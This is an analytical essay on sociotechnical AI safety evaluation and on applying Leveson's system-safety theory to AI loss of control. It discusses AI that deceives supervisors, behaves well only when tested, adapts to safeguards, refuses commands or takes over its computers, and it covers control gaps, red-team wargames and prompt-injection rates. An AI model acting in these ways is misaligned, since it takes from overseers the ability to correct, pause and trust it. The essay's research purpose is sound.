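Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to measure progress in safety with scores from a model. A year later, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that no such score can show whether people will be safe when they use the model. Dobbe had made a similar argument about where a system ends, but their paper turned it into advice on what to measure in systems that produce text, images, audio or video.

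Suppose people ask each of two chatbots 1,000 health questions. The older one gets 50 wrong, but its answers read awkwardly, so users check them and catch 30 of the errors. That leaves 20 false beliefs. The newer one gets only 30 wrong, but it writes so confidently that users catch just three, which leaves 27. An accuracy test would rank the newer chatbot first, although it misleads users more often.

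### The three layers

Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more of the surroundings than the one before:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Main methods | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system's outputs, training data and filters | Benchmarks, ratings by people, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output | The model's developer, with outside auditors as a check |
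| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system, and which people it works for | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | The company that builds the application |
| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments and other outside bodies |

Evaluators can work on all three at once. For example, an economist can estimate which jobs a model might affect before its release, and a psychologist can study why people trust confident machines without waiting for a particular product.

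Some harms are too small to notice in any single conversation. If a popular writing assistant nudges each user slightly towards the same ideas, every user may be content with the result while published writing becomes more uniform. Researchers could detect this only by studying many people's work.

### Following misinformation through the layers

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main worked example. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly dropped.

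At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system produces falsehoods. They can check its statements against a reference such as Wikipedia, or ask it questions that people often answer incorrectly and see whether it repeats their errors. But falsehood alone is a poor guide to harm. For example, a video of a cat scuba diving is false but deceives nobody. Evaluators therefore also need to judge how believable an output is and whether it concerns a sensitive subject, such as an election. Automated metrics can score how realistic an image looks, but critics have found that these scores match people's judgements poorly.

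At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether AI-generated misinformation deceives people. They show people real and synthetic items and ask which is which, or record what people believe before and after seeing them. Several studies cited by Weidinger and colleagues found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation did.

Experiments with people can also reveal problems with a remedy. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines, and readers then found the unlabelled headlines more believable. Labels on AI-generated images might have the same effect, and a company that tested only whether its labels were accurate would miss it. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to repeat this work with generative AI.

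The systemic layer covers public trust in the media and the amount of synthetic material in circulation. One study that Weidinger and colleagues cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, in places with different levels of access to an AI system. The places with less access serve as a comparison group, which makes the result easier to interpret. Trust is much harder to study. If it falls in the year after a chatbot's launch, the cause could be the chatbot, an election or a scandal at a broadcaster. The trust studies that Weidinger and colleagues suggest as models are about social media, so they demonstrate a method but don't provide evidence about generative AI.

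The boundaries between layers are loose. For example, tests of watermarks, the hidden signals that mark content as synthetic, fall under systemic impact, even though whether a watermark survives cropping is a technical question about software.

### What came from system safety

Weidinger and colleagues cite Leveson for their central premise, that the interaction of technical and social parts determines whether harm occurs. They also follow her in holding that testing components one at a time does not suit systems in which people and software interact freely, and that evaluation should start early, while problems are still easy to fix. They cite the study by Rismani and colleagues that applied STPA to an image generator. They do not cite Dobbe's work, including his paper with Raji.

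Most of the practical advice comes from social science. The experiments come from psychology, the close observation of workplaces from ethnography, and the studies of jobs and productivity from economics. Weidinger and colleagues also adopted social scientists' concern with validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Their example is a test for harmful stereotypes that scored how strongly a language model associated certain pairs of words. One pair was "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a bad score for harmless associations.

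"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" adopts Leveson's premise but not her procedure, which involves asking stakeholders in a particular setting to name the losses they want to prevent and drawing a control structure. It starts instead from six broad areas of harm assembled from earlier research, including misinformation, malicious use, and damage to society and the environment. This suits a developer whose model has thousands of uses, since nobody could hold a stakeholder workshop for each.

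It also makes some failures easy to miss. At the clinic described earlier, a researcher watching the nurse might see an urgent conversation drop out of her queue, but only if a patient's second message happened to trigger the failure that week. An analyst using STPA would look for this failure deliberately.

Weidinger and colleagues criticise older safety methods for adding up separate assessments and calling the total comprehensive. They then write that integrating results from all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they say little about how to do this. They later qualify this claim, accepting that evaluation will always miss some harms.

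### How little of the work looks beyond the model

Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, counting only those that had been applied to a generative AI system. Most evaluated capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact.

Coverage was patchy even within the capability layer. Three quarters of all the evaluations tested text, only four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent different groups of people, 60 covered text alone, and 17% dealt with links between gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Coverage was patchy partly because researchers reuse existing tests. Two tests of gender and occupation, written for a narrow problem in language processing, became standard measures of "bias" and then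 inspired similar tests for images.

A list drawn from one group's knowledge could easily be lopsided. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They covered academic databases, policy organisations' websites and companies' technical reports, and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, most of which still examined a model's outputs in isolation. The search covered only publications in English, and the team was again from Google DeepMind, but the better method makes the finding more credible.

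The imbalance is real, but counting evaluations overstates its significance. A benchmark that may take a few weeks to build counts the same as a hospital trial that may take years and from which researchers may learn far more. Companies also test products on users without publishing the results. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what companies know.

Neither survey goes beyond 2023, but later assessments suggest that the problem persisted for some time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that most evaluations still judged a model by its replies to individual prompts, while people were using chatbots as companions over many conversations. The version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University put studies involving human data at about 9% of papers at the top computer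 science venues. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) also criticized the common benchmarks and added that case-by-case studies rarely scale. Their co-authors included researchers from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so by then the complaint had spread well beyond one company.

### Can anyone do this in time?

A developer can reasonably object that nobody can test a general-purpose model in every setting where people will use it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest imagining likely uses, starting with the riskiest, and tracing the steps a user would take in each. They add that this can't replace monitoring how people actually use the model. Experiments on general tendencies also help, because their findings can apply to many products. One example would be a finding that people trust any chatbot that speaks in a warm human voice.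 These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a developer's list of likely uses will leave out the ones the developer didn't foresee.

Timing is a worse problem for the systemic layer. A study can measure a model's effect on employment only after the effect has occurred. Weidinger and colleagues describe this as a case of David Collingridge's dilemma about the social control of technology. People can still change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but it is hard to change by the time they know them. The dilemma is somewhat less severe for software, because a company can update it after release.

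They recommend forecasts, evidence from similar technologies, and limited releases that researchers watch closely. Each has a known weakness. Forecasters can estimate how many of a worker's tasks a model could do, but not whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job. A limited release can mislead because some effects change once everyone adopts the technology. For example, a writing tool may bring more customers to the first shop that uses it, and stop helping any shop attract more once they all use it.

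Studies with people are also slow and expensive, and companies that build AI often lack staff who know how to run them. Weidinger and colleagues concede the cost but point out that many of these companies already employ people to test whether products are pleasant to use, and that these teams could also look for harm. In 2023 they were sceptical of replacing human participants with language models, which would be cheaper, because the method was too new to support decisions about safety.

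Tests that are easy to run are also easier to game. Developers can run a benchmark every day and adjust the model until the score improves, and the score becomes a worse measure of the harm it was supposed to track. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want outsiders to keep some tests secret from the model's developers. A slow study of real users is harder to game, which partly makes up for the effort it requires.

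### The argument from misuse

Weidinger and colleagues accept capability tests as a useful early warning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize model testing more sharply in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their essay is mainly about misuse and doesn't mention Leveson, but they reach a conclusion similar to hers by a different argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only say that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The attachment makes the email criminal, but the model that wrote the email never saw it, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, in the software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious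 addresses.

They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture has agreed. They still think refusing all nudity is a reasonable choice for a developer, because legitimate users lose little.

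That concession weakens the claim in their title, because it means a developer can sometimes make a product safer by changing the model, even when the model lacks the context to tell good uses from bad, as long as little is lost by refusing all such requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, took roughly this position, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

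The phishing argument also depends on how much of the crime the model carries out. A request to write only the email contains no sign of the crime, but an agent that researches the victim, builds the fake login page, sends the email and collects the passwords would have evidence of almost all of it. A careful criminal could split the job between several accounts, so the argument still applies to agents, but less well than to the chatbots of early 2024.

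Narayanan and Kapoor think adversarial testers should find out what a model newly enables attackers to do, rather than whether someone could misuse it, because the answer to that is always yes. They praise an OpenAI study of biological threats for comparing a language model with the internet, which earlier studies had failed to do. But the study measured only access to information, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to know whether AI would also help an attacker get the necessary laboratory and materials. Weidinger and colleagues would classify this as a human interaction study, so including people in a test doesn't guarantee that it covers the context that matters.

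### Three meanings of "sociotechnical"

Researchers who call for a sociotechnical approach don't all want the same thing. Weidinger and colleagues use the word to mean that evaluators should study the model together with the people and institutions around it. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* uses it in much the same way, and presents this wider view as common ground for researchers who have often been in conflict. An engineer could accept this meaning and still work only with other engineers.

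Others use the word "sociotechnical" to demand that more kinds of people take part. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe et al.) argues that making a system safe for everyone it affects requires public deliberation and the continuing participation of citizens. The same demand recurred at a Stanford workshop in November 2023 that brought together researchers on AI safety and researchers on fairness and accountability. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the talks.

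One speaker, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argued for wider participation from a mathematical result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several things, but a machine optimises a score that includes only some of them. Under certain assumptions, the machine will keep sacrificing whatever the score leaves out, because doing so doesn't lower the score, and the person will eventually be worse off than at the start. Hadfield-Menell then supposed that each of these things matters to a different person. In that case, the same mathematics implies that anyone whose interests the designers leave out will be actively harmed, as well as missing the benefits. The result assumes that the interests are independent. Audience members doubted that this holds in real systems, where a person left out of the score may share interests with someone included in it.

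Two projects at the workshop put participation into practice. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four groups marginalised in the United States and turned their discussions into rules for a language model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules. In both cases, the participants' rules differed from the developers'. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard benchmark.

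Anthropic's project was sociotechnical in how it chose the rules, but the result Valenzuela and Harding report comes from testing the model alone, so it can't show whether its users are any better off. Conversely, a company could study all three layers without ever letting an outsider decide which harms to look for.

The remaining meaning is political and concerns who gets to define safety. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who co-organised the workshop, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, asked this in the title of their 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* They observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and that Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. They thought governments and companies were setting priorities around a technical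 agenda that could not answer the most important questions.

At Stanford, Shazeda Ahmed added detail to this criticism by describing AI safety as a community with its own forums, forecasts, prizes and funders, closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Valenzuela and Harding note that such a community risks excluding other voices. This risk is a good reason to suspect the community of overlooking some losses, but it doesn't show that the dangers it worries about are imaginary. Lazar and Nelson themselves wrote of limiting both current and potential dangers.

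The disagreement affects policy. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* contrasted the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Adding layers to an evaluation can't settle such a dispute, because people have to decide what counts as harm before they can measure it.

### Who has to act on the result?

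Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face gave a talk on measuring social impact at the Stanford workshop. When someone asked afterward how to make evaluations have real consequences, she replied that it depends on the topic, since a finding that a model might help terrorists will get more attention than most. She added that an evaluation is only a signal about how people should use a model.

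In Leveson's terms, that signal is feedback, which a controller needs along with a goal, a process model and the power to act. At the clinic, a full set of requirements might be that the manager must restore the previous version of the model the same day if more than one in 200 urgent messages waits longer than an hour. This specifies a limit, a person and an action, whereas an evaluation that found longer waits under the new version would provide only feedback.

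Weidinger and colleagues supply part of the rest. They assign responsibility for each layer of testing and want results to reach decision-makers before a release. They also want companies to be able to delay or withdraw a product. But they set no result that would oblige a company to do either, for defensible reasons. An error rate that is acceptable in a tool for writing fiction may be unacceptable in one that summarises the news, and they think legitimate public processes should set the limits. Until someone sets them, a company could evaluate all three layers, publish poor results and release the model anyway.

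Narayanan and Kapoor describe another difficulty with giving developers the main responsibility for testing. A developer that discovers its model can produce dangerous text can train the model to stop. But a developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its model may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway, so it has a reason not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests, and suggest that the law require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more about a user's intentions than a single request does. The proposal gives a particular controller, the host, a duty and the feedback to carry it out. It applies only to models hosted for others, so it doesn't cover a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model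 on a private computer.

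## Control: applying the theory to AI that may resist it

The host in Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal controls how people use a model. Many AI safety researchers worry about "loss of control", meaning that one day nobody will be able to control the model itself. This differs somewhat from what Leveson means when she explains every accident as a failure of control.

### Two meanings of one phrase

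In STAMP, a train door that opens between stations counts as a loss of control, even if nothing resisted control. In her 2026 article, Leveson likewise defines risk by the controls' power to enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues found in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that definitions vary a good deal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* used the term more narrowly, for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association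 of security professionals, the 2026 edition allows that people might regain control at a cost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

Researchers also disagree about how fast people would lose control. Some fear a sudden takeover by a powerful system that escapes its developer. Others fear a slow disempowerment, in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer steer events, even if no machine rebels. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an early statement of the second view by the researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes harder as machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment.

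Four cases show how far Leveson's meaning overlaps with the usual one in AI safety:

| Case | Has the system left its safe limits? | Have people lost the ability to direct or stop an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor opens a train door between stations | Yes | No |
| Dutch officials rely on a risk classification system and accuse innocent families of fraud | Yes | No, officials could have stopped using it |
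| An AI refuses a command that would have put a chemical plant in a dangerous state | No | Yes, at least for that command |
| An AI takes over the computers it runs on and nobody can shut it down | Yes | Yes |

The refusal is adapted from Barrett and colleagues, who list an AI disobeying for the sake of safety as one route to loss of control. An engineer could remove the mismatch by making obedience a safety constraint, but someone would then have to decide what the AI should do when obeying is dangerous.

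The shared word "control" is useful because it draws attention to the people who are supposed to be in control. Someone who pictures only an escaping machine may never ask who in the company is allowed to switch it off, or how that person would find out that they should. But the word also covers problems of very different scale, and success at keeping train doors shut is little evidence about whether humanity can stay in charge of its future. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system safety assessment and loss-of-control risk assessment as separate priorities, although in STAMP they would be much the same task.

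Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely define control. They separate losing control of an AI from losing control of things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. By their definition, people are in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. A goal that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, doesn't count.

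People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, for example, judges may be unable to do their job. The courts would lack what Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. This is a useful addition to Leveson's four conditions because a judge could have a clear goal, legal authority, full information and a good understanding of the problem, and still have too many cases.

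Chin and colleagues reject engineering definitions of control as too narrow to cover politics or a classroom. That objection is weaker against Leveson, whose control structures already include legislatures and managers. Chin and colleagues' own definition is too broad to distinguish an overloaded court from an AI takeover on its own, since they accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and doesn't require superintelligence.

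### Leveson's diagram at the UK AI Security Institute

Leveson's theory had reached a government body by 2024. *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control* (2026), an essay based on a conference talk, describes its author's work that year on loss-of-control risk at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. The team there used Leveson's generic control structure as a starting point for some of its risk modelling. The essay gives no results from that work, so it is unclear whether the structure led the team to anything it would otherwise have missed.

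The author offers a very simplified version for AI. An AI agent and its user are at the bottom. Two sets of controls sit above them, one for research and development and the other for deployment and monitoring. Company leadership oversees both, and society, including regulators, courts and insurers, oversees the companies. The author asks whether the controller at each level can sense, understand, decide and act. A regulator might have the power to block a release but too few staff to understand what the company has told it. A company might understand its model well but still depend on logs to know what the model has done.

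On this view, people usually lose control in stages. A careless deployment, a court ruling or a law that fails to pass in time could weaken the controls well before any point of no return. The author thinks even acute disasters always have such a build-up. This is a fair generalisation from industrial accidents, but it can't be checked against AI takeovers because none has happened.

The staged account does suit slow disempowerment, which resembles the gradual drift towards danger that Rasmussen described in organisations. It also exposes a weakness in the upper levels of the diagram. Leveson would prefer companies to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in when they are unwilling or unable to. But she warns that standards can take years to develop and may lag behind current practice. A three-year lag might be tolerable for refineries, but an AI company can release several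 generations of a model in that time.

### Barrett's catalogue of causes

Barrett and colleagues, who worked in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, wanted to give safety engineers something more practical. They took the simplest control loop they could, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and asked how the AI could cause each part of the loop to fail. They put these causes in a table for analysts to use as prompts when writing loss scenarios, the last step of STPA.

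Several of the causes involve only the people supervising the AI. They may never have agreed on safety constraints, or they may relax the ones they have after a period without incidents because they mistake luck for safety. They may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because the business now depends on it. If the AI acts much faster than they do, they have to predict what it will do, and they may predict badly.

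Other causes are errors in the supervisors' process model of the AI. They will choose safeguards meant for a weaker system if they underestimate its abilities, and give it work it can't do if they overestimate them. They may also mistake good behavior during tests for proof that the AI shares their aims.

Barrett and colleagues consider only systems in operation, not in development. They exclude groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, malicious people, and the managers and regulators above the immediate supervisors. They also say that their framework isn't meant to address alignment or to decide whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems.

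Misaligned goals and deception appear throughout the table, so the exclusion of alignment presumably means that an analyst can record "the AI pursues a different goal" as a cause, but the framework offers no way to detect or change that goal. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part of the problem to somebody else. An engineer at Moerdijk who learnt that ethylbenzene might react with the catalyst could test it, whereas somebody who learns from the table that an AI might behave well only during tests can't settle the matter with another test.

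They tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found that the table was straightforward to apply and that many of its rows were relevant. But they had written the table themselves, and they didn't compare it with the unmodified STPA handbook or any other method.

### A developer rebuilt from public documents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues, examines a more realistic case, in which a developer uses AI coding agents internally. These agents can change the company's own code and might influence the systems used to train and test their successors. The team counts it as loss of control if people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit makes this definition more practical than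 most, because halting a change after it has caused serious harm is too late to prevent that harm.

The developer is generic. Carlucci and colleagues assembled it from companies' published safety frameworks, their reports on particular models, and laws such as California's SB 53. They assumed that it already had a reasonable set of safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code, and restricted environments for at least some agents. They then applied STPA and two other methods:

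- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for running a system, to see whether it leaves out any controllers, responsibilities or feedback.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks at how ordinary variation in linked tasks can add up to an accident even though nothing fails.

FRAM is Hollnagel's method, so the study combines tools from two theorists who disagree. The combination works better than their disagreement would suggest, because Leveson's tools cover the controls a company says it has, and FRAM covers how daily work may affect those controls.

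STECA produced about 50 items that were missing or inconsistent. The public documents described monitoring and enforcement in some detail but were much vaguer about who was in charge. Four control actions had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and producing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
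- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which SB 53 requires within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent

The technical safeguards had a similar gap. The documents described mechanisms that limit which resources an agent can reach and which commands it can run, but not who writes the policies they enforce or who checks whether those policies have loosened over time. Reviewers look at one code change at a time, so they may not notice the cumulative effect of many.

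Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance in the authority over deployment. An executive safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they report that the documents name nobody with the authority to reduce its use. That claim is too strong, because their own list of control relationships says the same officer can authorise or restrict the scope of deployment. The actual gap is the third item above, that the documents don't say who can pause a model already in use. This still matters a good deal, since an engineer who sees something alarming at night needs to know whom to call.

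These findings concern only the public record. A company may have an excellent procedure for pausing a model but not have published the name or job title of the person responsible. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this and treat each gap as a question for the company to answer. Their case is strongest on the duties under SB 53, because outsiders should be able to check whether a company meets its legal obligations.

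The STPA results are mostly about delay. In one scenario, staff recognise that they must stop an agent, but the company takes too long to approve the decision. In another, the warning sits in a queue. In both, the command to stop the agent arrives after the harm, even though every component works.

Applying FRAM suggested how good safeguards could weaken through ordinary work. Staff grant exceptions to the rules so that colleagues can finish urgent jobs, and they drop alerts that have never caught anything. Code changes increase while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressure for speed drives all of them, so several safeguards weaken together.

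A safeguard can also become outdated as soon as the company replaces its agent with a more capable one, because monitoring tuned for the old model may not suit the new one. Over a longer period, as agents write more of the company's code and tests, reviewers judge new work against a standard the agents helped to set.

These patterns are plausible, but nobody has shown that they occur. Hollnagel designed FRAM for studying how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how companies intend the work to be done. They also used language models to suggest loss scenarios and patterns of drift, which could have skewed what they considered. They did report discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

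Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of a model would not have revealed any of this. That is true, but nobody would expect a benchmark to reveal who can pause a deployment. A better comparison would be with what an experienced auditor would find in the same documents without STECA. Their practical recommendation doesn't depend on the result of that comparison. They want companies to report figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, or the number of code changes per reviewer, with summaries for the public and the full data for an auditor in confidence. Regular figures could show drift that a safety framework published once a year would not.

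### What if the AI plans against its controllers?

The patterns found with FRAM can all occur even if the AI doesn't want to escape control. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM is based on the assumption that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted to its safeguards would violate that assumption.

The same is mostly true of system safety in general. An aircraft can surprise its pilot, but it doesn't study the pilot and adapt. The badly wired indicator lights on the Air Force's relief valve would have misled every operator in the same way, and rewiring them would have fixed the problem. A capable AI with aims of its own might respond to the repair, so a safeguard could stop working because the AI had learnt about it.

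The other half of the argument is about how far an AI's influence could extend. According to the 2026 essay on loss of control, most machines can't affect the people who regulate them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could "act back" on any level of the control structure. It might leave its supervisors with false information. If it took over research jobs, fewer employees would be there to notice and report a problem. It might also influence managers, regulators and voters through persuasion or lobbying. An AI could do these things in pursuit of its own goals or because somebody told it to.

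These two possibilities threaten all four things that Leveson says a controller needs. An AI could affect the information its controllers receive, what they believe about it, what they can do, and even what they want. A control structure that is good enough for a chemical plant might therefore be inadequate for such an AI, and an analyst who treated the AI like a chemical plant would miss the problem.

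How much AI resistance to control matters now depends on what AI can do. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report treats loss of control as possible if systems developed certain abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Leveson's concern about AI is more modest. She expects it to make automated plants harder to supervise for operators, who already lose track of what the automation is doing. Losing track can cause an accident even if the machine doesn't resist control.

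System safety is also less naive about deception than the objection suggests. Its controlled processes have always included people, who sometimes hide things from those who oversee them, as Boeing did with its regulators. A safety constraint such as "no agent may change the records of its own activity" applies whether a violation comes from a software bug or a hostile plan. Barrett and colleagues could therefore list deception as a cause without changing the theory.

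The hard part is finding the scenarios. An analyst who overlooks one accident scenario in a hundred may be lucky for years, but an intelligent opponent would look for the one the analyst missed.

### Borrowing from security

Security engineers routinely face intelligent opponents, and they have their own version of Leveson's method, called STPA-Sec. It follows the same steps, but when analysts write scenarios they also ask how somebody could cause an unsafe control action on purpose. Accidents and attacks often involve the same design flaws, so correcting a flaw may prevent both. Researchers in Vienna criticized the method and proposed changes in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016).

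*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a rare test of STPA-Sec against people trying to beat it. In an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, defenders used the method to protect an imaginary swarm of AI-controlled drones guarding a military base. Attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version of the method to plan ways of causing harm. Both teams named the same four losses, but the defenders cared most about deaths and injuries and the attackers about obtaining sensitive information.

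The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which the defenders had anticipated 10. Ten of the 21 were at least partly successful. The defenders also omitted a hazard that the attackers had listed, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. It evidently does, but missing half of them would be alarming if the opponent were a powerful AI. The exercise was small, and no second team of defenders used another method, so it can't show whether STPA-Sec did better or worse than the alternatives. The results also depended partly on judgement, since the outcome of at least one attack needed practical testing. An AI working inside a company might know far more about its safeguards than these attackers knew about the drones. The clearest lesson is that defenders should have somebody else attack their analysis before they trust it.

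### Can people manage something cleverer than they are?

Barrett and colleagues also reply to the objection that superior intelligence doesn't automatically defeat a control structure. A chief executive directs an organisation of thousands of people who collectively know and can do far more than the executive. They note that analysts have applied STPA to systems of this kind, where reporting lines, budgets and audits let a weaker intelligence control a stronger one.

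They qualify the comparison by noting that AI may differ from a human organisation in its speed, in how hard it pushes towards a goal, and in how widely it can deceive. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's rate. A meeting that was weekly for the executive would happen every 50 weeks for the staff, and most of the executive's decisions would be out of date before anyone received them.

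The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the person in charge would be as competent as an executive. In a 2023 analogy quoted by AI Impacts, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has hardly any adult allies. The child has the legal authority but can't tell good advice from flattery. By Leveson's four conditions, the child can act but has a poor process model and little reliable feedback.

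Allies may be the most important part of that story. Real executives rely on accountants to check managers, on rivals to report each other, and on courts to punish fraud, rather than outwitting their whole staff. This works because employees have different interests and find it hard to keep a large conspiracy secret. It's unclear whether a workforce of AI agents would have the same divisions, especially if many of them were copies of one model. If developers could build in such divisions, by giving different systems separate roles and reasons to report each other, the comparison with a company would be much more reassuring. Developers can't tell from an organisation chart whether this would work, because it depends on how the AI systems behave.

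Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, and say there can be no evidence for this yet. They also acknowledge that such an AI might be impossible to control, but argue that modelling could still be worthwhile because it might show designers that they shouldn't build the system.

A finding that the controls are inadequate would be valuable, and the analysis doesn't have to be complete to produce it. If nobody has the authority to pause a model, or a pause would take effect too late, the controls are inadequate however the AI behaves. A favourable result is much harder to trust. The analysts might have found every gap, or they might have underestimated the AI, which is one of the causes of failure in Barrett's table.

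## Layers, probabilities and safety cases: the competing imports

An incomplete analysis may be enough to stop a release, but a company that wants to go ahead needs some reason to believe its safeguards will hold. Much of what AI developers and governments have borrowed for this purpose comes from parts of safety engineering that Leveson distrusts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to assess dangers that have not yet caused harm, including scenario planning, probabilistic risk assessment, structured expert judgement, diagrams of causes and consequences, and "systems thinking". Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett had reviewed risk techniques for AI companies in 2023.

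A company might take a little of everything on such a list, but some of the items fit together badly because Leveson developed her accident theory partly as an alternative to probabilistic risk assessment.

Tegmark and colleagues also include a short section on system safety. Their example would fit Leveson's approach. When a company finds worrying behaviour in a model, the risk depends partly on whether staff can raise it with senior leaders. But they describe a system safety assessment as a check that a critical system keeps working as intended despite human error, disloyal insiders or broken parts. Leveson would call much of that reliability, which does not guarantee safety. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed even though its software worked as its requirements specified.

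### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, illustrates it with a version of Reason's Swiss cheese diagram. The slices represent training that discourages harmful behaviour, product controls such as filters, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm or recover from it.

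Prompt-injection attacks are a good reason to want more than one layer of defence. In these attacks, someone gives a model an input crafted to get round its safeguards. The attacks have become less successful, but attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. A success rate of only about 7% per try would be enough to produce that result, if each try were independent and equally likely to work.

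Tegmark and colleagues adopt what they call a defence-in-depth model, but they use the phrase more loosely. They divide research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. These aren't layers in Reason's sense, because a risk assessment doesn't prevent harm by itself and its findings guide the other two activities. If the assessors overlook a danger, the developers may not train against it and the monitors may not look for it.

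Layers of protection add less safety the more often they fail together, as the Bhopal disaster showed. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that how often layers fail together is a crucial question for AI safety too.

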